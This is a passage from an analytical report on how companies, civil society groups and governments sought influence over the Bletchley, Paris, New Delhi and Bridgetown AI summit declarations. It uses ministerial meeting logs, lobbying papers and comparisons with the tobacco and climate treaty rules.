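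The weeks before the government published its objectives on 4 September matter most for the agenda. Donelan met DeepMind on 24 August and Anthropic on 29 August, according to DSIT's log for July to September. On 29 August she also held a round table with eight organisations, including the TUC, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The government's announcement on 4 September named the civil society participants but neither company. However, the log gives the purpose of the company meetings only as "Meeting on AI", and they may not have been about the summit, because the companies had other business with the government, including their promise in June to give British researchers early access to their models.

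The log for October to December, from DSIT (2024), is more specific, with 34 entries between 9 and 31 October that list the summit as the purpose of a meeting. Seven are for Donelan and the rest are for Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI. In 24 of the 34, the minister met a single company. Donelan met DeepMind and OpenAI on 9 October, and Hugging Face and Cohere on 18 October. Berry met 20 firms between 20 and 30 October, including xAI, Mistral, Palantir and small British start-ups.

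Only three civil society groups had their own meetings about the summit. Berry met UKBlackTech on 26 October, then the consumer association Which? and Connected by Data on 30 October, two days before the summit and the same day as the open letter. The other entries include round tables at the British Academy and the Royal Society, where academics could speak but not meet a minister alone.

Only half of the 24 companies were on the guest list. For the others, including the chip maker Cerebras and the voice-assistant firm PolyAI, a meeting may have been a consolation for missing the event. A minister with 20 such meetings in 11 days probably did a good deal of briefing and reassuring as well as listening. All 34 meetings took place at least five weeks after the government had published the objectives, so they could have affected the wording of the declaration but are very unlikely to have affected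 the choice of subjects.

Counting entries can overstate or understate access. On 17 October, Donelan's log lists a joint round table with techUK on frontier AI safety, with more than 130 names attached. Berry's log for the same day lists a techUK round table with 16 names, all of them also in Donelan's entry, so the two ministers were probably at the same event. If each of the 130 had spoken for one minute, the event would have lasted over two hours. A firm in that room had far less opportunity to argue for a change than OpenAI did in its own meeting, but each counts once in a tally of organisations consulted.

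Other relevant meetings are missing from the 34 because officials described them vaguely. Donelan's entries describe the Royal Society event on 25 October only as an "AI workshop", while Berry's describe it as a discussion of the summit. Donelan also met the AI company Inflection on 23 October "to discuss AI", nine days before its representatives went to Bletchley. Berry is also Viscount Camrose, and the earlier log calls him Jonathan Camrose, so a search of both logs for one name will miss the meetings listed under the other.

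The logs' omissions are more important. Clifford and his fellow representative Jonathan Black dealt with companies directly, but they were not ministers and have no entries of their own. Clifford appears only as a participant in Donelan's round table with investors on 25 October. A separate log from DSIT (2024) covers the department's most senior officials and records that the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, met the company Scale AI on 2 November, the summit's second day. Neither log covers the less senior officials who normally draft and revise a text.

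The records also came too late for anyone to act on them. The April to June log from DSIT (2023) is dated 5 December 2023, a month after the summit, and the October log is dated 21 March 2024.

Freedom-of-information requests could fill some gaps. One request produced DSIT's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), which covers spending but not contacts. Minutes of the company meetings do not appear to be public. A request for them might fail, because British law lets departments withhold material about policy-making or relations with other states when they judge that the public interest favours secrecy. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists adds little, because it covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff, and the October meetings were mostly with companies representing themselves.

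### Working groups before Paris

France gave many more people a formal part in the preparations. More than 700 participants joined five groups, which met regularly from summer 2024 and covered work, trust, public-interest AI, innovation and culture, and global governance, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The organisers also reported consulting 800 companies and civil society organisations, and holding five civil society meetings that drew more than 500 organisations. These totals overlap by an unknown amount, and they come from publicity material that presented the summit as inclusive.

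The governance group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, listed 52 members, including seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The press kit gives 70 partners for the same work, perhaps because it included people the group had only consulted. The trust group, which dealt with safety and security, included more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies, according to the press kit.

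Civil society thus outnumbered companies in both groups, but the way the governance group reached its conclusions shows that a seat may bring little influence. Singh and Verdier, the two chairs, wrote that the variety of issues called for the design of a governance system for AI, and admitted in the same sentence that the group had not properly debated the question. On that point they spoke for themselves, and the balance among the other members made no difference. They also wrote that the group's discussion of how to make standards and policies compatible was inconclusive.

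Membership did give companies access to a survey of the field that competitors and critics outside the group could not consult. The group compiled this review of existing governance initiatives from reports by the organisations running them. Its rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they could not verify those reports, but they left it available to members, the international organisations concerned and officials working on a related UN agreement.

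A steering committee oversaw the five groups, with representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions as well as of academia, business and civil society. It met five times and set the groups' general direction, so a company on the committee was closer to the organisers than one in a group of 200. The AI Action Summit press kit does not give the number of companies on the committee. It lists a dinner at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, to which President Macron was to invite his counterparts and "a few leading figures in artificial intelligence". The EU's member states had approved the final text by then, so the dinner is unlikely to have changed it, though it may have influenced governments still deciding whether to sign.

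French ministers' private contacts before the summit are harder to trace than British ones. France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life runs a public register of lobbyists. Registered organisations report once a year on the subjects they lobbied about and the kinds of official they approached, but they do not have to name the officials or give the dates of meetings. Even a full set of reports would therefore not show whether a company met the summit team before or after a particular draft.

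### New Delhi and Bridgetown

India organised its preparations around seven working groups, which it called "chakras". Their subjects were human capital; inclusion; safe and trusted AI; science; resilience and efficiency; access to AI resources; and economic development and social good. There appears to be no published breakdown of their members into governments, companies and civil society like the one for the Paris governance group.

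Company chiefs had a prominent public role. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spoke at the summit, and the programme for 19 February included a round table for chief executives. A revised draft of the declaration had gone to EU officials nine days before that, so a researcher would be more interested in any earlier conversations. India has no statutory register of lobbyists that might record them. Its Right to Information Act lets citizens request documents from public bodies, but they have to know which documents to ask for.

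Some critics inferred industry influence without such records. One told the news agency AFP that the breadth of support for the New Delhi Declaration, and especially the American signature, marked its agenda as "AI-industry approved", according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. This inference rests on who accepted the declaration, which could reflect heavy lobbying, but also a host that wanted every large power to sign and wrote a text nobody would refuse.

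Published information on Bridgetown is just as sparse. Organisers expected about 150 participants, in person or online, including AI industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues. More than 250 took part. 谭 wrote that they came from government, technology companies, AI safety bodies, academia and civil society, but did not say how many came from each.

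Microsoft is the one company whose contribution is on record. Its president, Brad Smith, said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but had to spread faster, particularly in the global South, allAfrica reported. The summit's call for more investment in AI capacity in the global South suits Microsoft, which sells AI services there. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already proposed a fund for the same purpose, and the Barbadian hosts had their own reasons to want it.

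The available figures for all four meetings look like this:

| Meeting and record | Governments | International organisations | Companies | Academia and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, guest list | 27, plus the host | 7 | 40, including related bodies | 46 |
| Paris, governance group | 29 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Paris, trust group | More than 20 | Several | About 30 | About 50 |
| New Delhi, seven working groups | No breakdown found | No breakdown found | No breakdown found | No breakdown found |
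| Bridgetown, more than 250 participants | No breakdown found | No breakdown found | No breakdown found | No breakdown found |

Civil society and academia have more places than companies in every row that can be filled in. In British ministers' individual meetings about the summit, companies outnumbered civil society groups by 24 to 3. Both sets of figures describe access accurately, so someone could cite the first to show that industry was marginal or the second to show that it dominated. Critics have more reason to worry about the British log, because an individual meeting gives a better chance to make a specific request, but the log covers only one country and a single month.

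None of these figures include private contacts outside the preparations. Some of these contacts are public knowledge. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), for example, reports that King Charles III hosted technology leaders in Britain in December 2026, where they unveiled principles on the existential risks of AI. But a telephone call between an executive and a head of government's adviser would normally go unreported, and it could matter more than a place on any list.

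### Rules at tobacco and climate talks

Other international negotiations have had to decide how to deal with industries that have a stake in the result. The strictest approach is in the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law.

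Guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008 explain what this means. Their premise is that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with those of public health. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and should make those meetings transparent. Governments should keep the industry's employees off their delegations to treaty meetings and refuse voluntary codes that the industry offers as a substitute for enforceable law. The guidelines are not themselves binding and countries follow them unevenly, but campaigners can use them as a standard for judging a minister's meetings.

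Climate talks have no such rule. Oil and gas companies can attend the annual UN climate conferences through trade associations and other accredited observers, or as members of a government's delegation. However, the UN climate secretariat began requiring participants to disclose their affiliation when they registered for the 2023 conference in Dubai. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, compares the resulting participant lists with company and trade association records to count people with ties to the fossil-fuel industry.

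The coalition's count rose nearly fourfold, from 636 in 2022 to at least 2,456 in Dubai. This does not show that lobbying grew as much, because the Dubai conference was far larger than its predecessor and the new rule exposed connections that participants could previously leave out. The coalition counted at least 1,773 in Baku in 2024 and more than 1,600 in Belém in 2025. These are counts of people with a tie to the industry, some of whom may not have lobbied anybody.

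Disclosure has also had a persistent gap. In Belém the secretariat asked participants from outside government to reveal who was paying for their attendance, but exempted people with government badges. A company can therefore avoid the question by having its staff travel with a national delegation, which may also get them into rooms closed to observers.

### Whether AI summits should have similar rules

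The case for disclosure is that outsiders currently cannot check basic claims about access. If a host announces that it consulted 800 organisations, outsiders cannot tell which of them met the drafters, who paid their representatives or what they requested. That makes it harder to detect slanted advice from companies with a commercial interest in the text. The same applies to campaign groups and philanthropic funders. An institute that argues for strict rules may have a donor with strong views, which its name on the Bletchley guest list would not reveal.

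The main objection to applying Article 5.3 to the summits is that AI companies have expertise the organisers need. They build the most capable systems and often know about a model's abilities, failures and security before anyone else. Without them, governments might misdescribe the technology in the text or ask for tests nobody could run. The companies are also supposed to act on what the summits agree. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should turn down voluntary codes offered in place of law, whereas governments at the Seoul summit welcomed voluntary commitments from AI companies as an achievement. Following the guidelines would therefore end one of the main things the summits do.

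This is a good argument against excluding companies. The tobacco rules also rest on the premise that the industry's interests can never be reconciled with the public's, which is much harder to defend for AI because most governments want more of it. But the argument is weak against disclosure. An engineer's explanation of how to test a model is just as useful if the public knows that she gave it and who employs her. Governments could publish the date, participants and general subject of a meeting while keeping security-sensitive details confidential. They also have more expertise of their own than before the Bletchley summit, since several have set up AI safety institutes, although those institutes still rely partly on companies for access to unreleased models.

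Disclosure rules would have drawbacks. People may speak less frankly if they expect publication, and a small charity would find the paperwork more of a burden than Google would. The rules could also push conversations into channels they do not cover, as may already happen with government badges at climate conferences. A rule limited to summit guests would do little, because the more valuable access comes months before the summit.

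The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat to impose a disclosure rule on every host, so each host would have to adopt one itself. Switzerland, the next host, could publish a running log of outsiders' meetings with its drafting team, listing their employers, their funders and any wording they submitted. If it did this during negotiations, rival groups could respond to a proposal before it reached the final text, and researchers could later compare each submission with the drafts before and after it.

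## What companies asked for, and how their home governments carried it

Ministers' diaries give the date of a meeting but rarely what the visitor wanted. However, companies and their trade associations publish many of their demands. Several did so before the Paris and New Delhi summits, and in March 2025 a larger number wrote to the US government about its AI policy. Anyone can compare these papers with the declarations, but companies choose what to publish and may ask for something else in private.

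### Demands before Paris and New Delhi

TECH7, a group of technology associations from the G7 countries, published a long list of demands for the Paris summit. Its members include techUK, Germany's Bitkom, the American association ITI and the Europe-wide DIGITALEUROPE. TECH7 (2025) asked governments to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. It wanted voluntary guidelines, technical standards from industry-led bodies such as ISO, and national rules similar enough that AI products could cross borders easily. It also made requests that a campaign group might make, calling for thorough testing of AI systems before release and safety mechanisms to deal with autonomous weapons.

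TECH7 dated this paper 7 February 2025. The EU's member states had approved the final text of the Paris statement the evening before, so the paper almost certainly had no effect on it. TECH7's members may have made the same points to the French organisers earlier, since the group had already issued a declaration in April 2024 and a letter on AI governance that October. A researcher would need evidence of any such contacts to argue that TECH7 influenced the statement.

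The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, started much earlier ahead of the New Delhi summit. On 6 November 2025, BSA (2025) presented an agenda for AI adoption in India at an official pre-summit forum. IT Brief India reported that BSA wanted India to align its data-protection law with the responsible use of personal data for training AI models. BSA also wanted open, industry-supported standards for showing where content came from. These are mostly requests about Indian law, and the summit gave BSA an occasion to make them.

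BSA introduced a worldwide version of the agenda in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to the programme for its *Enabling Global Enterprise AI Adoption for Impact*. The speakers included William Kimmitt, the US under secretary of commerce for international trade, and S. Krishnan, the secretary of India's IT ministry, according to CIO and Leader's *Enterprise Software Leaders Lead AI Adoption Discussion at AI Impact Summit*. This gave BSA excellent access to officials, but the declaration was dated 19 February, so the event came too late to affect its wording.

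Companies that mainly use AI also attended. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business association, sent a delegation chaired by the bank JPMorgan Chase. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, said the delegation advocated policies that would increase AI adoption.

### Five demands beside the texts

The table compares five of these demands with what governments adopted in the statement of the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris and the declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

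| Demand | Who made it | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the Hiroshima AI Process | TECH7, for Paris | They acknowledged it in a list of existing initiatives |
| Test AI systems before release | TECH7, for Paris | Nothing on testing before release |
| Keep guidelines voluntary | TECH7, for Paris | In Paris they noted earlier "voluntary commitments"; in New Delhi they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
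| Promote widespread adoption of AI | BSA, for New Delhi | They saw "unprecedented potential" in wide-scale adoption |
| Adapt data-protection law to model training | BSA, for New Delhi | Nothing on data-protection law |

The mention of the Hiroshima process is very weak evidence of influence. The G7 governments, including France, created that process and would probably have cited it without prompting. It also appears alongside the work of the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD and several others, which looks more like diplomats trying not to leave anyone out than a response to lobbying.

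On testing, governments adopted less than the industry's own associations had publicly requested, which is evidence against the assumption that companies always ask for weak wording and get it. The omission cannot count as a success for TECH7's stated position. TECH7 may have meant the request and failed. Or it may have included testing because it sounded responsible and required little of its members, and the same paper warned against "overly prescriptive rules".

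The closest match between company requests and the declarations is on voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" appears once in the Paris statement and ten times in the New Delhi Declaration, which is about the same length. In the New Delhi text, it describes almost every initiative that governments mention. "Industry-led" is also a fairly distinctive term, but TECH7 had used it about technical standards, a year earlier and for another summit. The Indian and American governments also preferred voluntary approaches, so the wording is nearly as likely without company influence as with it.

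BSA asked for wider adoption more than three months before the New Delhi summit, early enough to affect the text. However, the Indian hosts already wanted to promote AI's use in development, and BSA said its later, global agenda aligned with the summit's pillars. BSA's high score on preference attainment is therefore weak evidence that its lobbying influenced the text.

India can change its data-protection law without a summit declaration, so the declaration's omission of the subject is hardly a defeat for BSA. The omission of copyright is more notable, because governments in Paris had included the protection of "intellectual property rights" among the questions for AI governance, and the New Delhi text has no such phrase. This suits AI developers who train models on copyrighted work. It does not show that they asked for it, since the New Delhi drafters also left out much else from Paris,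 including gender equality and consumer protection.

Businesses had conflicting interests in the Paris summit, so a claim that "industry" got its way there needs to specify which businesses. Publishers' interest in copyright, for example, conflicts with that of AI developers. After the summit, the head of the Association of American Publishers told members that French colleagues had given her a "mixed read-out", according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers See Mixed Messages in Paris AI Summit* (2025). The Paris text also calls for "avoiding market concentration", which TECH7 had not requested and the largest AI companies had little reason to want. Smaller competitors, including French ones, had more to gain from it.

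### From Washington to New Delhi

Companies can also influence a declaration indirectly through their home governments, which have leverage because they can refuse to sign. A company persuades its government to adopt a position as policy, the government's diplomats press the host, and the host changes the draft. The company's lobbying takes place entirely at home, perhaps many months before the diplomats approach the host. The United States is the best place to look for this route, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the government published what they asked for.

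In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a forthcoming AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's global affairs chief, replied for the company on 13 March. He asked the government to keep representing "American company interests in safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. Google wanted the administration to promote "pro-innovation approaches internationally" and to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers".

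Fourteen trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Foreign Trade Council, had written to President Trump the day before. They asked him to use diplomatic and economic tools to deter foreign governments from adopting harmful AI rules (NFTC, 2025). They complained about the EU by name and worried that other countries would copy its approach. They also wanted the United States to shape the AI agenda "at all major international fora", and listed the UN, the G7, the G20, the World Trade Organization and the OECD. They did not mention the AI summits, so applying their request to New Delhi is a reasonable inference.

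These requests reached people who were willing to listen. Lehane called the administration "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. It is harder to tell whether the requests changed anything, partly because there were so many. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments, so almost any position the government took would have matched somebody's request, and a match is very weak evidence of influence.

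Borrowed phrases might have been better evidence of influence, but the process made borrowing hard to trace. OpenAI's submission includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution", so an official could properly have copied a sentence from it and left no sign.

The biggest companies had strong views on the plan but "don't all want the same things", according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). OpenAI, for instance, proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's rule on AI chip exports, but moving more countries into the top tier. The Trump administration instead scrapped the rule, one clear case of it not following OpenAI's proposal, though other companies, including the chip maker Nvidia, had wanted the rule gone.

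The administration released its plan in July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In a short passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", it complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that did not fit American values. It told the State and Commerce Departments to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation.

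The administration's argument resembles the associations' letter in its general direction and in four of the bodies it names: the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. These four are obvious ones to name. More significantly, the associations had argued mainly about market access and trade, while the administration put China first and added a complaint about culture that their letter did not contain. Only five months earlier, ITI, as a member of TECH7, had helped present the Hiroshima process, with its code of conduct, as a "cornerstone" of cooperation.

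Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, took the position to New Delhi in February 2026. Kimmitt, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and Ambassador Sergio Gor accompanied him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He told other governments that putting their people first meant building their own AI capability, starting with the best technology available, which in his view was American, rather than joining efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. He announced several programmes to help them finance and use American technology.

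Kratsios went further than the associations had asked when he argued that AI governance "must be local". They had urged the government not to "leave the field to others" and to build a global consensus around an American-led framework for standards. A company selling in 50 countries may well prefer one set of light rules to 50 different national ones. In practice, Kratsios was closer to the associations than his language suggests, since he also announced an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents, and the United States signed the declaration.

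The New Delhi text contains wording that fits the American position, such as a promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". But Kratsios did not mention in his speech any wording that his government had requested from India. A revised draft had been circulating since at least 10 February, so if American diplomats changed the text, they probably did so before he spoke. Many other governments, including India's, also like references to sovereignty.

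The US Chamber of Commerce was pleased. Six days after the date on the declaration, Torres and Richards (2026) wrote on its behalf that rejecting centralised governance would let American firms expand exports "without additional regulatory burdens". They also welcomed the emphasis on deployment because it matched the strengths of American industry. They did not claim that the Chamber had caused any of this. Business associations have a motive to exaggerate their influence, so the lack of such a claim is slight evidence against a large role for the Chamber, though it might have thought it wiser to let the administration take the credit.

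The public record shows that companies asked for American advocacy abroad, that the administration adopted a policy of that kind, and that its delegation defended the policy in New Delhi. It remains an inference that the companies' requests changed the policy, that the policy changed what American diplomats asked of India, and that India altered the draft as a result. Each of these steps could be plausible and the whole sequence still unlikely. If each had an even chance of being true, assuming the one before it was, the chance of all three would be one in eight, though these odds are invented for illustration.

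Another, simpler explanation is that the administration already held these views. Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI leadership on 23 January 2025, within days of taking office. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February, when the United States also declined to sign the statement. The March submissions all came later and quoted the administration's words. Lehane cited Vance's speech in his opening paragraph. Google repeated Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote that it "concurs" with him and quoted him at length. Stieffatre, in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*, also noted that the administration had already criticised the EU's rules and threatened tariffs over them.

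On this evidence, the 2025 submissions did not create the American hostility to global AI rules, though they may have strengthened it or affected details. Companies may also have had influence before January 2025, during the election campaign or the transition, when there was no official request for comments to put their views on the public record. Some officials came from the industry and needed no persuading by lobbyists. Kratsios, for example, had been an executive at the AI company Scale AI. Such backgrounds make shared views more likely and the effect of lobbying harder to separate from the government's own opinion. By October 2025 the Chamber was telling Kratsios that it "strongly supports" the plan (Richards, 2025), but this doesn't show that it had persuaded him, since an association would write the same to an official who already agreed with it.

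### Europe in the week of the Paris summit

European companies used the Paris summit to ask the EU for lighter rules. More than 60 of them backed the EU AI Champions Initiative, which launched during the summit. It called for a much simpler regulatory framework and announced that investors had set aside €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded the same week by announcing a €200 billion investment programme, which included the initiative's €150 billion, and promising to "cut red tape". The Commission's 2025 work programme, published on the summit's second day, included plans to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Commission also pledged to reconsider its proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*.

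The Commission takes months to prepare a work programme, so it did not make the change between Monday and Tuesday, despite the striking timing. Pinsent Masons traces the change to September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, criticised the AI Act's requirements in a report on European competitiveness. Von der Leyen promised then to act on the report. Companies had been making the same complaint for years, and Draghi may have heard it from them. If they influenced the change, they probably did so through that slower process, and the summit mainly gave the Commission a good occasion to announce the result.

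None of this shows influence on the Paris statement. The Commission's announcements concerned European law and spending. The Commission negotiated the statement for the EU, but the public papers do not show whether it asked the French hosts for wording that companies wanted. The text it accepted includes nothing about cutting red tape.

Trade associations can also lobby governments other than their own. DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House in March 2025, repeated TECH7's Paris recommendations and called for G7 countries to work together on a consensus-driven approach. Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi suggest that this appeal had little effect.

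### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

Outsiders can see a company's private demand, the record of a meeting and the amended wording for one earlier text, the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported on documents about it that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default, which would bring heavy duties, including on documentation and human oversight. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In the same paper, OpenAI asked officials to drop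 a proposed amendment that could have classified systems as high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work.

The position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 no longer contained the wording that would have made general-purpose systems inherently high-risk. Parliament had instead created a separate category for "foundation models", with fewer duties. OpenAI told Time that it supported the new category and that it had written the paper at the request of European policymakers.

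This is far better evidence than exists for any summit declaration. The demand was specific, it came before the change, and the new text moved towards it. But the file, as Time described it, had no note from an official attributing the change to OpenAI's paper. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so even if companies caused the amendment, OpenAI's share is unclear. Other things had also happened in the meantime, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which led policymakers in Brussels to reconsider general-purpose models.

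Whether Parliament's text was a move towards stricter or more lenient treatment of OpenAI also depends on the earlier draft used for comparison, so a critic and a company spokesman could each be right. The text was stricter than the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but more lenient than the amendments under discussion in 2022.

The documents also give reason for caution about the public demands from Paris and New Delhi. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that governments should regulate powerful AI, when few people knew what his company had asked for in Brussels. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may favour regulation but dislike a particular clause. Still, a researcher who estimated OpenAI's ideal point from Altman's speeches would have placed it too close to strict rules. TECH7's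 request for testing before release might mislead in the same way.

### Lobbying budgets

Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly. In the United States, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. By 2025 each was spending roughly $3 million a year. Meta spent far more, $24 million in 2024, but most of that had nothing to do with frontier AI. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. In Brussels, the digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying, according to a 2025 count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

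Some of the money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites the group as an example of current lobbying and expects AI companies to fight any future government attempt to restrain AI development in much the same way.

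None of these totals can be tied to a single declaration. American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies, so the US figures leave out meetings with French or Indian officials about a summit text. The reports list subjects but do not divide the spending among them, so a company that spent $1 million in a quarter might have devoted nearly all of it to copyright, export controls or a Pentagon contract. EU figures are yearly and equally broad.

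Spending is a poor guide to influence. TECH7's recommendations for Paris probably took its members a few weeks of staff time, and an executive who can phone a minister directly can lobby without a budget. A company's spending can also rise because it is losing, as it hires more lobbyists to fight a law it failed to stop earlier. A researcher studying a summit declaration would learn more from a single dated email to the drafting team than from ten years of spending reports.

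## Accounts from participants and critics: how Bletchley's agenda was set

The main sources on why the British government focused the first summit, at Bletchley, on frontier AI are official announcements, interviews and complaints from critics. Nobody has published documents about the summit like those on OpenAI and the AI Act. There is no public series of drafts, and any written requests from companies to the organisers remain private.

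These sources suggest three explanations. Large AI companies may have steered the government towards future risks, or researchers and donors who feared a catastrophe may have persuaded it. The government may also have wanted a diplomatic role and chosen a subject that offered one. All three could be partly true, since different people may have influenced the decision to hold a summit, the choice of subject and the wording.

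### From white paper to summit

In March 2023 the government's white paper on AI promised a "pro-innovation" approach. Ministers wanted to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" and rely on existing regulators, according to GIXtools' *UK government outlines five objectives for AI Safety Summit*. The white paper gave little space to existential risk, the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival.

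Concern grew quickly that spring. ChatGPT had made AI's progress visible to the public, and an open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the largest systems. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI". That same month the government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, and in June it made Hogarth the chair.

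When Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, they discussed risks including "existential threats", according to the joint statement the UK government published. He also presented Britain as "well placed to lead" international talks on safeguards.

Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave TIME more detail for *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They said that after some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November and got them to agree to let the government test new models before release. If this account is right, the executives did not persuade him at that meeting to hold a summit.

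The timing is doubtful, however. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the declaration that fits this description on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, or the sources may have merged two conversations when recalling them. The joint statement mentions neither a summit nor early access to models. Even if Sunak raised the subject himself, the executives could have influenced him through their public warnings. In a speech on 12 June, he cited "the very pioneers of AI" as his reason for taking extreme risks seriously.

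By then he had announced the summit, during a visit to Washington. Three of the five objectives that the UK government published in September mention frontier AI.

The organisers later said they would concentrate on two risks, misuse (for example in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. Their introduction to the summit also contains the best textual clue to outside influence. In it, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" today's most advanced models. It acknowledged building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors". In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with a very similar definition. Governments then used almost the same words as the UK definition in the Bletchley Declaration.

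The organisers' acknowledgement makes it very likely that outsiders influenced this part of the text. It does not show which outsiders, because company staff and independent researchers had been writing about "frontier" models together. Borrowing a definition also gives outsiders far less influence than letting them choose the agenda would.

### The safety policies that companies published

Before the summit, Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, the day after Sunak gave a speech on AI's risks, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* named six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

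The UK government had asked about nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", which means managing risk as models become more powerful. The term resembles the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released that September. The government also published its own overview of good practice, on which it had worked with companies, academics and civil society, according to the same document. Companies thus helped describe the practices that readers could use to judge the companies' own policies.

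In the declaration five days later, governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Six of the largest developers had just published such plans, so this wording added little to what they were already doing. But they had published them because a British minister asked, and the passage is at least as likely to reflect the British government's wishes as theirs.

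After Sunak announced the agreement on early access, officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to copy a model. The companies refused, TIME reported, and the government dropped the request once it realised that it could run its tests through a chat interface. Officials had concluded that it was better to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them. If the same officials advised on the declaration, they may have avoided demands that the companies would resent, even without being lobbied.

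### The open letter and the organisers' case

More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed the 30 October open letter to Sunak. The signatories listed in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) include trade union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States, as well as Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry.

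The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks. They said these risks came from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted governments to deal with harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm's decision, unfair profiling for a loan, or biometric surveillance. They also complained that a few big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group went further, accusing the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set Britain's agenda.

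The signatories were right that the companies had access and that the agenda centred on future systems, but they offered no evidence that the companies caused the government to choose that agenda. Many of them represented people whom the organisers had left out, so they knew about the exclusion first-hand but knew little about the discussions inside government.

The government does not seem to have replied directly to the letter. The closest it came was the organisers' introduction to the summit, which it last updated the day after the letter. The organisers did not dismiss bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that national governments and existing international bodies could handle them best. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, whose work they did not want to duplicate. They also defended keeping the meeting small. After the summit, the government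 told Parliament that it had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders".

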